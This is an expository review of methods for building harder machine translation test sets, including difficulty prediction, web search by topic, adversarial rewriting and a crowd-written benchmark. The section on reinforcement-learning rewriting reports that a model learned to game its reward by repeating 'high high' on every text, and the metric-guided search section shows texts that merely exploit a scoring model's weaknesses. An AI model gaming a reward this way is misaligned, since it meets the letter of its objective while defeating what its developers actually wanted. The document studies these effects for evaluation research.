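They tested 22 systems, counting versions of a model with and without reasoning separately, and had an LLM judge score the translations. From Chinese into English, the average was 92.7 on FLORES and 86.8 on HardMTBench. The main aim was to increase the differences between systems, which the filter did only in part. The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores, first for all 22 systems and then for the ten best on each test set:

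| | FLORES | WMT 2025 | HardMTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all systems | 7.9 | – | 15.7 |
| Chinese–English, ten best | 1.3 | – | 1.8 |
| English–Chinese, all systems | 8.4 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| English–Chinese, ten best | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the range of scores across all systems is about twice as wide on HardMTBench as on FLORES. From Chinese into English, most of the increase comes from weaker systems falling further behind, and the ten best score almost as close together as they do on FLORES. From English into Chinese, HardMTBench spreads out the ten best about three times as much as WMT's 2025 set does, although WMT's set has the wider overall range. HardMTBench would therefore help a developer choose between leading systems mainly when translating into Chinese.

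The rankings on FLORES and HardMTBench are similar, with a correlation of 0.88. Changing the metric can affect the rankings more than changing the test set. Hy-MT2-30B, a translation model from Tencent, where Li and colleagues also work, ranks in the middle with the LLM judge and first with the trained metric xCOMET.

The results by domain are a reason to doubt the hardness score. These are six of the 12 domains, with scores averaged over all systems and both directions:

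| Domain | Hardness (H) | LLM judge's score | Technical terms matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 76.3 | 92.0 | 58% |
| Law | 77.4 | 91.9 | 59% |
| Education | 64.2 | 90.3 | 50% |
| Sports | 61.8 | 87.4 | 56% |
| Media | 64.8 | 82.8 | 55% |
| History | 81.8 | 75.7 | 45% |

Across the 12 domains, the rank correlation between hardness and translation scores is 0.06, so there is almost no relationship between them. Finance and law count as hard because they are full of specialist knowledge and terms, yet systems score highest on them. Perhaps language models have been trained on so much financial and legal text that they translate it well. Alternatively, the LLM judge may miss wrong terms, since the translations contained the expected term less than 60% of the time in both domains. Some of the mismatches will be correct synonyms, so a specialist would have to check a sample. The hardness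 score may still work for choosing between texts within a domain, but domain averages cannot show whether it does.

The filter also makes it hard to compare domains. Taking the 833 hardest texts from a pool of 20,000 keeps the hardest 4%, but taking 833 from a pool of 2,000 keeps 42%. A domain can therefore end up with harder texts because its pool was larger. To avoid this, a developer can take the same percentage of the hardest texts from every domain, say the top tenth, and then draw an equal number at random from each of these groups.

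## Selecting difficult texts from a larger pool

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, WMT's annotators gave the best system in each language pair 90 to 100 points on almost every text, and that the top systems made hardly any errors from English into Spanish. Such a test set is saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that their averages hardly differ. One remedy is to collect far more texts than the test set needs and keep the hardest to translate. Human scoring would identify them, but scoring the whole pool would cost more than the finished test set, so the developer needs a cheaper way to predict difficulty.

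### What makes a text difficult

Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty, for a given system and target language, as the score of that system's translation. If a system gets 60 on one text and 90 on another, the first is harder for that system in that language, though it may be easy for another system or in another language. This definition suits a developer who wants to find texts that current systems translate badly. But human scores are noisy, so a text can also count as difficult because its annotator was unusually strict.

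One of the hardest English texts in the 2024 set, according to a model that predicts difficulty, was "City get a nice easy draw at home." Every word is common, but a translator has to recognise "City" as a football club and "draw" as the lottery that decides who plays whom, not a tied match. The easiest texts included the single word "Washington". Words with several meanings, like "draw", are among the most frequent problems in the Last Translation Benchmark, along with metaphors, cultural knowledge and features of particular language varieties.

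Other papers measure difficulty in different ways. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) ranks 6,028 segments partly by how much people had to edit each system's output, which is closer to what a translation agency pays for. *ComplexityMT* (2026) compares translation quality with the levels from A1 to C2 that language teachers use to grade texts. A text with a low reading level can still be hard to translate, since a beginner may know every word of the football sentence and mistranslate it.

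### Testing the predictions

To test a method of predicting difficulty, Proietti and colleagues compare its ranking of the texts with the ranking by human scores, separately for each system. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of texts and checks whether both rankings agree on which text is harder:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of text pairs that the human scores and the predictions put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T₂ the number tied only in the predictions. Suppose a system scores 60, 75 and 90 on texts X, Y and Z, and a method predicts that X is hardest, then Z, then Y. The method orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Proietti and colleagues average τ over all systems in a language pair and then over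 the language pairs.

Studies of automatic metrics often compare several translations of the same text. That would not work here, because most of these methods never see a translation and so predict the same score for every translation of a text. The main test used WMT's 2024 data for nine language pairs, each with 11 to 16 translations per text:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Word rarity | −0.040 |
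| Syntactic complexity | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.080 |
| Command A as judge | 0.104 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
| PreCOMET, difficulty version | 0.153 |
| Several translations, scored by MetricX | 0.166 |
| Several translations, scored by xCOMET | 0.177 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Ceiling for methods that see only the source | 0.224 |

The simplest methods measure a text's length in tokens, the rarity of its words in a large reference collection, or its syntactic complexity, meaning how deeply the phrases of a sentence are nested. Of these, only length is of much use. Word rarity does slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because headings and single names contain few common words such as "the" but are easy to translate. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) describes an earlier challenge set whose makers combined length, rare words and rare sentence structures with the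 uncertainty of a translation model.

LLM judges read only the source text and estimate, on a scale from 0 to 120, how well a translator would need to know the language. Naming the target language raised Command A's correlation from 0.072 to 0.104 but made little difference to GPT-4o's. Both models did worse than counting tokens. They are now old, and a current model might do better, but the prompt may also be at fault, since modern translation systems seldom lack language proficiency.

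A more compute-intensive method has several models translate each text and averages the scores an automatic metric gives the translations. Proietti and colleagues used three language models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 72B and Command A) and the largest version of NLLB. The developer has to repeat the translation and scoring for each target language. The method also selects texts that these models translated badly, so the test set will be biased against them.

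Sentinel-src-24 is a small language model that can assess source texts without their translations. It was trained on source texts paired with human scores of their translations, but it did not see the translations. Its predecessor from 2024 was used to show how much of a score can be predicted from the source alone. Training takes about four hours on one consumer graphics card, and the trained model can scan a large collection with little compute. Its training data ended with WMT's 2023 results, so it had not been trained on the 2024 texts. A later version, Sentinel-src-25, was also trained on the 2024 results, so the same test would overstate its performance.

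### What a correlation of 0.18 allows

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.182 would mean that Sentinel-src-24 ranks about 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable for telling a customer that one contract will be harder to translate than another.

The ceiling is also low, at 0.224. Proietti and colleagues calculated it by averaging each text's human scores over all systems and languages and using this average as the prediction. It is low because systems fail on different texts, texts vary in difficulty between languages, and annotators disagree. A real method would struggle to match this ceiling, because the average includes the score being predicted. Using a separate average for each target language raises the ceiling to 0.301, which suggests that future methods could gain more from considering the target language than from analysing the source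 more closely.

Weak predictions are more useful for choosing many texts at once, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If predictions and scores follow bell curves with Sentinel-src-24's correlation, then of the 1,000 texts predicted to be hardest in a pool of 10,000, about 210 would be among the actual 1,000 hardest, compared with 100 in a random selection. The other 790 would still, on the whole, be harder than average.

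The human scoring method affects how much length matters. On three language pairs with MQM scores, length had a correlation of 0.222, higher than the method that uses several translations (0.207) and slightly lower than Sentinel-src-24 (0.246). Because MQM scores fall as texts get longer, a developer who measures difficulty with MQM will partly be measuring length.

### Keeping the hardest quarter

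Proietti and colleagues then used the methods to select the hardest quarter of the 2024 texts, and looked up the human scores for the selected texts:

| Selection method | Average ESA score | Translations with 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 21.0% |
| Command A as judge | 83.0 | 16.1% |
| Text length | 82.7 | 14.1% |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 79.1 | 12.1% |
| Several translations, scored by xCOMET | 78.3 | 13.3% |
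| Actual human scores | 74.9 | 13.3% |

Selecting texts by their actual translation scores lowers the average by 9.5 points. Selecting them with Sentinel-src-24 lowers it by 5.3 points, and selecting them by length lowers it by only 1.7. The Sentinel-src-24 result is good for a model that is not given the translations, although about one translation in eight still gets full marks.

How much selection lowered the average score depended on the domain. Selecting texts with Sentinel-src-24 lowered it by 6 points for fiction but by only 2.4 for news, where even selecting by the actual scores lowered it by no more than 4. For speech, selecting the longest quarter of the texts made that part of the test set easier than selecting a quarter at random (average scores of 82.0 and 80.3).

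To estimate typical quality, the developer still needs a random sample of the pool.

### Long texts, garbled texts and unlucky systems

Any method of selection can favour texts for reasons other than difficulty. The difficulty predicted by Sentinel-src-24 correlated with text length at 0.66, while difficulty based on human scores correlated with length at only 0.22. The model therefore relies on length far more than the human scores justify. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) reports further evidence. A text generator trained to write texts that Sentinel rates as difficult soon produced single, very long sentences, but this did not happen when the reward came from COMET scores of actual translations.

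Long texts cost more to score. If the selected texts are twice as long as average, the same budget pays for about half as many. A simple remedy is to sort the pool into bands by length and take the hardest tenth of each band. The test set then has the same mix of lengths as the pool, and short texts are compared with other short texts instead of with whole paragraphs.

Selecting difficult texts could also favor garbled ones, which are hard to translate for uninteresting reasons. Texts that Sentinel-src-24 rated as difficult had slightly fewer errors per word than others. But people had already checked the 2024 texts, so there was little garbled text to choose, and the result is weak evidence about raw web pages or automatic transcripts.

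The selection could also put some systems at a disadvantage. When Proietti and colleagues compared the predictions with each system's scores, Sentinel-src-24's predictions matched the scores of the online service Online-B better than average and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro worse than average. A test set built with Sentinel-src-24 might therefore be especially hard for Online-B and comparatively easy for Gemini. The differences could be due to chance, because the averages cover few languages.

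Human translators have trouble with different texts than machines do. The correlation between scores for a human translation and a machine translation was 0.109 to 0.137, compared with 0.151 to 0.221 between two machine systems. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 had the most similar score patterns. Selecting texts that are hard for machines should therefore lower the machines' scores more than the human translator's. A human lead on such a test set could be partly due to the selection, so randomly chosen texts are better for comparing people with machines.

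### Hard texts that don't separate systems

A very difficult test set doesn't necessarily rank systems reliably. A text that every system fails on lowers all the averages and leaves the order unchanged. Proietti and colleagues measured how much their selections lowered scores, which doesn't show whether those selections also made rankings more reliable.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates these two properties. In a common version, the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly is

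P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers. Take two systems with abilities of 1 and 0, and let a be 2. On a text with a difficulty of 0.5, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so the text is good at telling them apart. On a text with a difficulty of 4, both succeed less than 1% of the time, and the developer learns almost nothing from scoring their translations.

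Proietti and colleagues consider item response theory inapplicable to translation because translation scores are continuous, not right or wrong. That seems too strict, since a developer could count every score of at least 85 as a success, though this would discard some information. One version of PreCOMET, another model that reads only the source, learned to predict difficulty as the theory defines it and reached a correlation of 0.153. In practice, estimating a text's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) requires scores from many systems, so the theory is more useful for trimming a test set that many systems have already translated than for choosing texts from a new pool.

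An easier way to find texts that are likely to separate systems is to check how much the systems' translations differ. WMT did this when it halved its 2025 test set for human scoring, using chrF to measure the differences, according to Kocmi and colleagues. But chrF also counts harmless differences, such as a choice between two good synonyms.

*CULTURE-CMT* (2026), a benchmark of social media comments, is designed to exclude differences of style. A language model compares two independent translations of each comment and classifies them as differing in substance or only in style. Different readings of the source, slang, cultural references and missing context count as substance, while word choice and formality count as style. This is a sensible refinement, but it will overlook comments whose two translations contain the same misreading.

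### How WMT selected its texts in 2025

WMT first used predicted difficulty to build its test set in 2025, in four steps:

1. Sentinel-src-25 predicted the difficulty of every paragraph in the pool.
2. The organisers averaged the predictions for each document.
3. They kept the documents with the highest average difficulty.
4. They read these documents and discarded any that were garbled or otherwise unsuitable.

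The organisers did this only for news, speech and social media. The manual check was particularly important for speech, where transcription errors can make a text unintelligible.

Averaging by document keeps the context intact, but it can exclude the hardest paragraphs. Suppose the model predicts scores of 50, 95, 95 and 95 for the paragraphs of one article and 80 for every paragraph of another. The second article has the lower average (80 against 83.75), so WMT's method would select it, although the first contains the paragraph most likely to be mistranslated. A developer looking for failures could instead rank documents by their hardest paragraph and still show annotators the whole text.

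Difficult texts are also harder for the people who write the references. Kocmi and colleagues mention this as a reason good references were especially hard to get in 2025. A developer who selects for difficulty should therefore budget for a second translator to check the references.

The scores left more room for improvement than in 2024. The best system in each language often scored below 90, although at least one system scored 90 or more on most segments. Some of these high scores are probably luck, because the highest of about 20 noisy scores will usually be too high. Sentinel-src-25 does not fully explain the best systems' lower scores, because annotators scored only the half of the test set on which the translations differed most.

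Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, provide another comparison of the two years. They measured difficulty as 100 minus the score from an LLM judge:

| Domain | Difficulty, 2024 | Words per segment, 2024 | Difficulty, 2025 | Words per segment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 8.3 | 73 | 17.3 | 145 |
| News | 6.4 | 54 | 14.3 | 95 |
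| Social media | 10.1 | 16 | 11.8 | 98 |
| Fiction | 8.3 | 38 | 9.9 | 117 |

Fiction provides a rough baseline because WMT did not select it for difficulty. It became 1.6 points harder, while its segments tripled in length. Speech and news became 8 to 9 points harder although their segments only about doubled in length, so longer segments probably do not explain the whole increase. Part of the increase for English news may come from WMT using only opinion pieces. Social media, where WMT used the difficulty predictions, became only 1.7 points harder, about the same as fiction. The organisers also chose those conversations by hand for variety and informal language, which may have left fewer texts to select from by predicted difficulty.

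The 2025 dialogues also show that longer texts are not always harder. They were the longest texts in the set, at 179 words per segment, but the easiest, with a difficulty of 5.7.

### One system on the 2024 and 2026 test sets

Comparing scores from different years is difficult because the systems change too. In their report on Cohere's translation model, Kocmi and colleagues avoided this problem by having people score the same system on WMT's 2024 and 2026 test sets. The system was stronger than Cohere's general-purpose model Command A+ but weaker than the new translation model. The table shows the share of segments with at least one major error:

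| Target language | 2024 test set | 2026 test set | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
| Arabic (Modern Standard) | 19.7% | 34.9% | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | +14.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | +6.3 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |
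| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | −10.6 |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.2 |

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the 2024 set is much easier and nearly solved for widely spoken languages. The average supports the claim that it is easier, but "nearly solved" is an overstatement. A hospital would probably not accept a major error in about one segment out of six. A test set can be too easy to rank the best systems even when their translations still contain errors that matter to users.

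The share stayed about the same for Italian, however, and fell by a third for Korean. Without these two languages, the average rises from 14.3% to 26.5%. A change of annotators may explain the exceptions. The two evaluations took place in different months, with slightly different groups of annotators and different competing systems. The labels on the scoring scale also changed, although Kocmi and colleagues expect this to have had little effect on how annotators marked major errors. If the Korean annotators in the 2024 evaluation were unusually strict, for example, the share could have fallen even though the texts became harder. Differences between annotators could also have exaggerated the increase in other languages.

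Longer segments could explain some or all of the average increase, because a segment with more words has more chances to contain a major error. If such errors occur independently and at a constant rate per word, segments would have to be ln(0.760)/ln(0.842) = 1.6 times as long to produce the observed fall in the share of segments without a major error, from 84.2% to 76.0%. WMT's English segments grew by more than that between 2024 and 2025, from roughly 35 words to about 110. If the 2026 segments were about as long as those of 2025, length alone could account for the increase, and the 2026 texts might have fewer major errors per word.

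However, the comparison doesn't include error rates per word, and segments in some domains may have been shorter in 2026 than in 2025 because speech now came in single utterances. Dividing the number of major errors by the number of source words in each set would be a fairer test. Segment length can't be the only influence on these figures, though, because it can't explain the differences between languages.

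The 2026 task was also harder in other ways. WMT planned to count it as a translation error if a system didn't follow the instructions attached to a text. Kanojia and colleagues report that the social media and news texts, as well as the software files, contained formatting codes that translations had to preserve exactly. WMT's plans did not mention selecting texts by predicted difficulty. The higher error rate is therefore evidence that the 2026 test set was harder for this system, but not that difficulty sampling was the reason.

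### Searching the web by topic

Prediction methods can only find hard texts that are already in the pool. Xu and colleagues therefore searched the web, using topics to decide where to look. They started from broad categories such as science, business and law, and had a language model repeatedly divide each topic into five narrower ones until they had about 3,200. To sample a topic, the model searched Google and extracted a relevant passage from the results. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translated the passage into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the translations.

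Sampling 25 passages from every topic would have taken about 80,000 such steps. Xu and colleagues instead treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of many slot machines without wasting too many coins. At each step, their program did one of two things:

- With a fixed probability, often 70%, it tried a topic it had not sampled before.
- Otherwise, it took another passage from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, up to a limit of 25 passages.

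Repeated sampling reduces the effect of chance. If the first passage on a topic happens to be unusually hard, later ones will usually lower the topic's average difficulty, and the program will move on. Without the limit, the program could get stuck on one topic. After about 4,500 steps, it had found ten topics almost as hard as the ten hardest in the whole collection, using about 6% of the resources needed for a full search.

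These were the five hardest topics:

| Topic | Words per text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prison vs. jail | 29 | 39.5 |
| Leasehold estates | 32 | 29.6 |
| Future interests: reversions | 34 | 29.5 |
| Removal jurisdiction | 30 | 21.2 |
| Victim impact statements | 34 | 21.0 |

All five are harder than any domain of WMT's 2025 set, although the texts are much shorter. They concern law, and many of their terms belong to legal systems in the English-speaking world. In the United States, for example, a jail usually holds people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, while a prison holds people serving longer ones. Many languages use one everyday word for both, so a passage explaining the difference can become nonsense in translation.

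The result also shows that a domain label is a poor guide to difficulty. In *HardMTBench*, law was among the domains with the highest scores. Law as a whole may be fairly easy for current systems even though a few legal concepts are very hard. A developer who wants difficult texts should therefore search within domains. These five topics do not show that contracts in general are hard to translate.

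Difficulty carried over better between systems than between languages. The ten hardest topics for one system ranked between about 10th and 48th on average for another. The ten hardest topics for Chinese ranked about 314th on average for German, and those for German about 345th for Chinese. For Czech and Ukrainian, which are related, the corresponding ranks were about 56th and 21st. All these average ranks are within roughly the hardest ninth of the topics, so a shared test set can be fairly difficult for several languages. A developer needs a separate search to find the very hardest texts for one language.

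### When the search learns to please the metric

A search that follows an automatic score will find texts that the score rates badly, whether or not the translations are bad. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the search with different scores. The table shows the difficulty of the selected texts after 20,000 steps, according to two metrics with different scales:

| Score that guided the search | Difficulty by MetricX | Difficulty by LLM judge |
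|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 20.1 | 5.7 |
| LLM judge | 12.7 | 23.6 |
| Average of both | 15.3 | 18.0 |

The search with MetricX found texts that were extremely hard to translate by MetricX scores but caused few problems according to the LLM judge. Many of these texts probably exposed weaknesses in MetricX rather than in the translation systems. The search with the LLM judge transferred better, since its texts were also fairly hard by MetricX scores. But between steps 2,000 and 20,000, difficulty rose by 7 points on the judge's scores and by only 0.8 on MetricX, so the later part of the search may mostly have found texts scored as hard by the judge in particular.

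Xu and colleagues recommend guiding the search with the average of two different metrics, or ending it when a metric not used in the search stops rising. Both are good precautions, but two metrics can be wrong in the same way. Gemini also searched for the texts, translated them and scored the translations. A developer should have people score a sample of the selected texts and some randomly chosen ones before concluding that the selected texts are really harder.

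Cohere used a simpler form of translate-and-score search to select training data. Kocmi and colleagues report that an early version of its model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error. They had the model translate each document into a randomly chosen, widely used language, had a judge model check the translation for errors, and discarded the document if the judge found almost none. Selecting texts on which one model fails makes sense for training that model, but in a shared test set it would put that model at a disadvantage.

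A larger pool also yields harder texts. Xu and colleagues estimate that searching ten times as many topics raises the difficulty of the hardest ones by about 5 points. So if systems score lower on the hardest texts from a million documents than on the hardest texts from a thousand, they haven't necessarily become worse. To keep scores comparable from year to year, a developer can fix the size of the pool and the percentage of texts to keep, and publish both with the results.

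## Writing or generating difficult examples

Selecting texts from a pool works badly for very rare problems. If a problem occurs in one in 50,000 sentences, a developer has to collect about a million sentences to get 20 examples, and then has to recognise them. It is quicker to write the 20 sentences or have a language model write them.

### Challenge sets written by hand

Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 English sentences to test translation into French. Each sentence tests one difference between the two languages. In "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the French verb must be plural to agree with "calls", although the singular noun "mother" comes right before it. Nearly all the words appeared at least 100 times in the researchers' training data, so a failure would probably come from the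 grammar, not an unknown word. Three French speakers answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored other mistakes. All three gave the same answer for almost 90% of the translations.

Google's neural system did best on the challenge set, with 68%. For the other systems, challenge-set scores had little relation to BLEU scores on an ordinary WMT test set. When the researchers trained a phrase-based system (the older technology) on more French text, it gained 2.3 BLEU but only one percentage point on the challenge set. Their own neural system beat the improved phrase-based one by just 0.4 BLEU, but by 21 percentage points on the challenge set.

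Some of that lead may come from the choice of sentences. Isabelle and colleagues chose them partly using their knowledge of where phrase-based systems went wrong, which put those systems at a disadvantage.

WMT has invited outside groups to contribute such collections, or test suites, every year since 2019. The organisers mix each group's texts with the main test set, the competing systems translate everything, and each group evaluates the translations of its own texts however it likes (WMT, 2026). The organisers hope to find serious flaws that would otherwise stay "hidden in the average".

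In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) wrote 465 items similar to exercises for trainee translators. They used pass/fail rules to test ten of that year's best English–Russian systems. The systems fell into three tiers, in roughly the same order as in WMT's official ranking. Even the best systems had trouble with items that required deep understanding and rephrasing, which novice translators also find hard.

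A test suite can also consist of authentic texts. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) uses Reddit posts and adds a version of each in standard English. By comparing translations of the two versions, a developer can see how much the nonstandard writing contributes to the system's errors.

In 2026, WMT explicitly allowed groups to use language models to write and evaluate test suites, as long as this doesn't bias the results. Researchers have tried several ways to generate difficult texts, and bias is a problem for most of these methods.

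### Rewriting a text until a system fails

*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* describes a method called MT-breaker, which imitates how experts look for weaknesses. Its developers watched seven specialists test a translation system. All seven at some point copied text from the internet and edited it, and six tended to keep changing an input after a small error to provoke a larger one. MT-breaker automates this:

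1. A translation system translates a text.
2. A language model reads the text and the translation, and rewrites the text to make it harder.
3. The system translates the new version, and the process repeats for ten rounds.
4. An average of two automatic scores decides which version had the worst translation.

In one example, a pilot plans to practise "stalls and slow flight". The rewritten version adds spins and "some unusual attitudes". In flying, "attitude" means the angle of the aircraft, so translating it as a state of mind is an error.

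The developers started from 100 English texts from WMT's 2024 set and tested four translation systems in five target languages. They also had the model invent texts instead of rewriting real ones, either with ten rounds of feedback or by keeping the hardest of ten attempts made without feedback. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* reports these averages, with naturalness rated from 0 to 100 by a language model:

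| Texts | Translation score, LLM judge | Translation score, MetricX (rescaled) | Naturalness | Different topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT originals | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 247 |
| Rewritten originals | 67.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 262 |
| Invented, with feedback | 45.4 | 57.9 | 29.8 | 148 |
| Invented, hardest of ten | 73.9 | 72.9 | 54.2 | 131 |

Texts invented with feedback were by far the hardest, but they were the least natural and covered fewer topics than the originals. Rewriting real texts kept their variety and most of their naturalness.

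The effect was smaller when professional annotators scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's translations into Czech and German. Their scores were about 7 points lower for the rewritten texts than for the originals in one language and 3 points lower in the other, while the two automatic scores fell by 18 and 10. Scores for professional human translations of the same texts also fell, by about 5 and 2 points, so the rewritten texts were harder for people too. The annotators marked some of the invented texts as untranslatable.

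A text that breaks one system is usually harder for other systems as well, but not equally so. These are the average automatic scores of two systems on the originals and on two sets of rewritten texts:

| Texts | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Rewritten to break Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| Rewritten to break Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 | 77.4 |

The two systems tie on the original texts, but each scores 4 to 6 points below the other on texts written to break it. A developer could therefore make either system look better by choosing the other as the target. MT-breaker's developers warn against comparing systems on texts that target only one of them, and suggest comparing each system's score on the texts that target it. Here those scores are 76.7 and 77.4, almost a tie. The developers also rewrote texts to be difficult for all four systems at once. OpenAI's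 o4-mini, which was not one of the four, scored 92.0 on the originals and 85.2 on the rewritten texts.

### Optimising against a difficulty score

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words instead of having a language model rewrite the text. They chose the replacements using Sentinel-src-25, the model that WMT used to predict difficulty. Because Sentinel is a neural network, a program can calculate roughly how its prediction would change if any one word were different. The program tries the most promising replacements, keeps about 50 versions of the text, and repeats these steps. In the stronger of two variants, it first makes the text as difficult as possible, even if the result is nonsense, and then changes more words until the text is again predictable to a language model.

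One text began as "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." Halfway through, it was about a "bone sensitive shopping duo", and it ended as "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Its predicted difficulty rose from 53% to 71%, but the final sentence has almost nothing to do with the original and is not obviously hard to translate.

Across five languages and three translation systems, the average score on the trained metric xCOMET fell from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.82 for the rewritten ones. Simply asking a language model to replace two words lowered it to 0.86. The human ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, are less encouraging. Translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, each with a margin of error of about 0.3, while grammaticality fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and plausibility from 4.4 to 2.8. Grammaticality and plausibility thus ended below the middle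 of the scale, although Kalikman and colleagues call the texts reasonably grammatical and plausible. One rewritten text contains the phrase "these methods will not mince to people", which has no clear meaning and so cannot be translated correctly.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite texts so that they are harder to translate. The model wrote several versions of each text. A version earned a reward if its translations got lower COMET scores than those of the original, and smaller rewards for correct grammar and for keeping roughly the same length and meaning. Training then made the model more likely to write like the versions that had earned the most. Once trained, it can rewrite new texts without using a translation system.

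| | Original texts | Rewritten before training | Rewritten after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, WMT 2025 texts | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| COMET, WMT 2024 texts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Translation quality, human rating | 56.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 |
| Naturalness, human rating | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Grammaticality, human rating | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |

The results depended on the reward used in training. When the reward was based on Sentinel's predictions, Sentinel rated the texts as harder, but their COMET score was 0.66, slightly higher than that of the originals. This is another reason to be cautious about the word replacements, which also relied on Sentinel.

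After 2,000 training steps, the rewritten texts covered about as many topics as the originals (400 and 403). After 3,500 steps, the model had learned a trick that worked on every text, and it wrote "high high" 1,965 times. The researchers therefore used the version from step 2,000, although later versions scored lower on COMET.

They also considered whether the texts were harder to translate only because they were less fluent. They point out that translation quality fell by 15 points and naturalness by only 7, and that among the 50 rewritten texts that people rated, the less natural ones were not translated significantly worse. Fifty texts are too few to rule out a moderate link, but clumsy English probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A bigger limitation is that the people rated translations by NLLB, a 2022 system that had also supplied part of the reward. Current language models might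 translate the same texts without difficulty.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

For the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues asked people to write the examples and offered co-authorship to anyone with ten accepted examples. Between May and September 2026, they collected 3,456 accepted examples in 109 languages. Most are short texts, 19 words long on average, and 6% include images, audio or video. Nearly three quarters involve translation into English.

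Contributors write a text and a correct translation, then see how up to ten systems translate the text. They look for a shared mistake and write one or more verification rules that describe what a correct translation must get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule. Contributors can submit an example only if their own translation passes all the rules and no more than two of the ten systems' translations do. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the example is fair and that the mistake matters. For instance, "We looked for a match" would be unfair without context, because even a person couldn't tell whether "match" refers to fire or to a game. Contributors needed ten attempts on average to produce a valid example.

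One example for English–Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for "nurse", *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the men's record shows that the nurses are men. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. The verification rule is that the translation must not use *sestra* or a similar word.

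A language model that overlooks the men's record while translating may overlook it again while judging a translation. Given the rule, it only has to check for one word. The score is also easy to interpret, since it is the percentage of examples on which a system passes all the rules. But a translation can pass and still contain mistakes the rules don't cover.

To test systems, Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 text-only examples that were especially difficult and whose translations differed. The table compares three ways of scoring some of the results. The open model Gemma 4 was both the verifier, which checked translations against the rules, and a generic judge, which scored translations from 0 to 100 without the rules. Twenty-two annotators also scored translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

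| Translator | Shown to contributors | Passed all rules | Generic judge | Annotators, without rules | Annotators, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 43.8% | 83.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 34.4% | 87.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | no | 21.0% | 84.7 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | no | 14.7% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | yes | 12.0% | 84.8 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
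| Google Translate | yes | 2.9% | 61.9 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Most of these systems produce translations that need at most light proofreading, according to the judge's scale. The judge also ranks five of the six systems above the human translator. The annotators disagree with the judge, and their ranking of the human translation and the six systems matches the verifier's except that two adjacent entries are swapped.

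The average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8% when systems were given the rules before translating. The models can therefore produce an acceptable translation, but without the rules they usually produce the obvious, wrong one. Some of the improvement is trivial, though, because many rules contain the answer. One rule, for example, lists *Artikel* and *Paper* as acceptable German translations of "paper" and excludes *Papier*. When the models had to write their own rules first, the pass rate rose only to 12.9%.

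### How much of the result comes from the selection

The acceptance rule lets no more than two of the ten systems pass any example, so their average pass rate can't exceed 20%, however good they are. Their actual average on the 911 examples is 15%, but because of this limit, that isn't evidence that machine translation usually fails. Differences between the systems are more informative, because the rule still allows a single system to pass every example.

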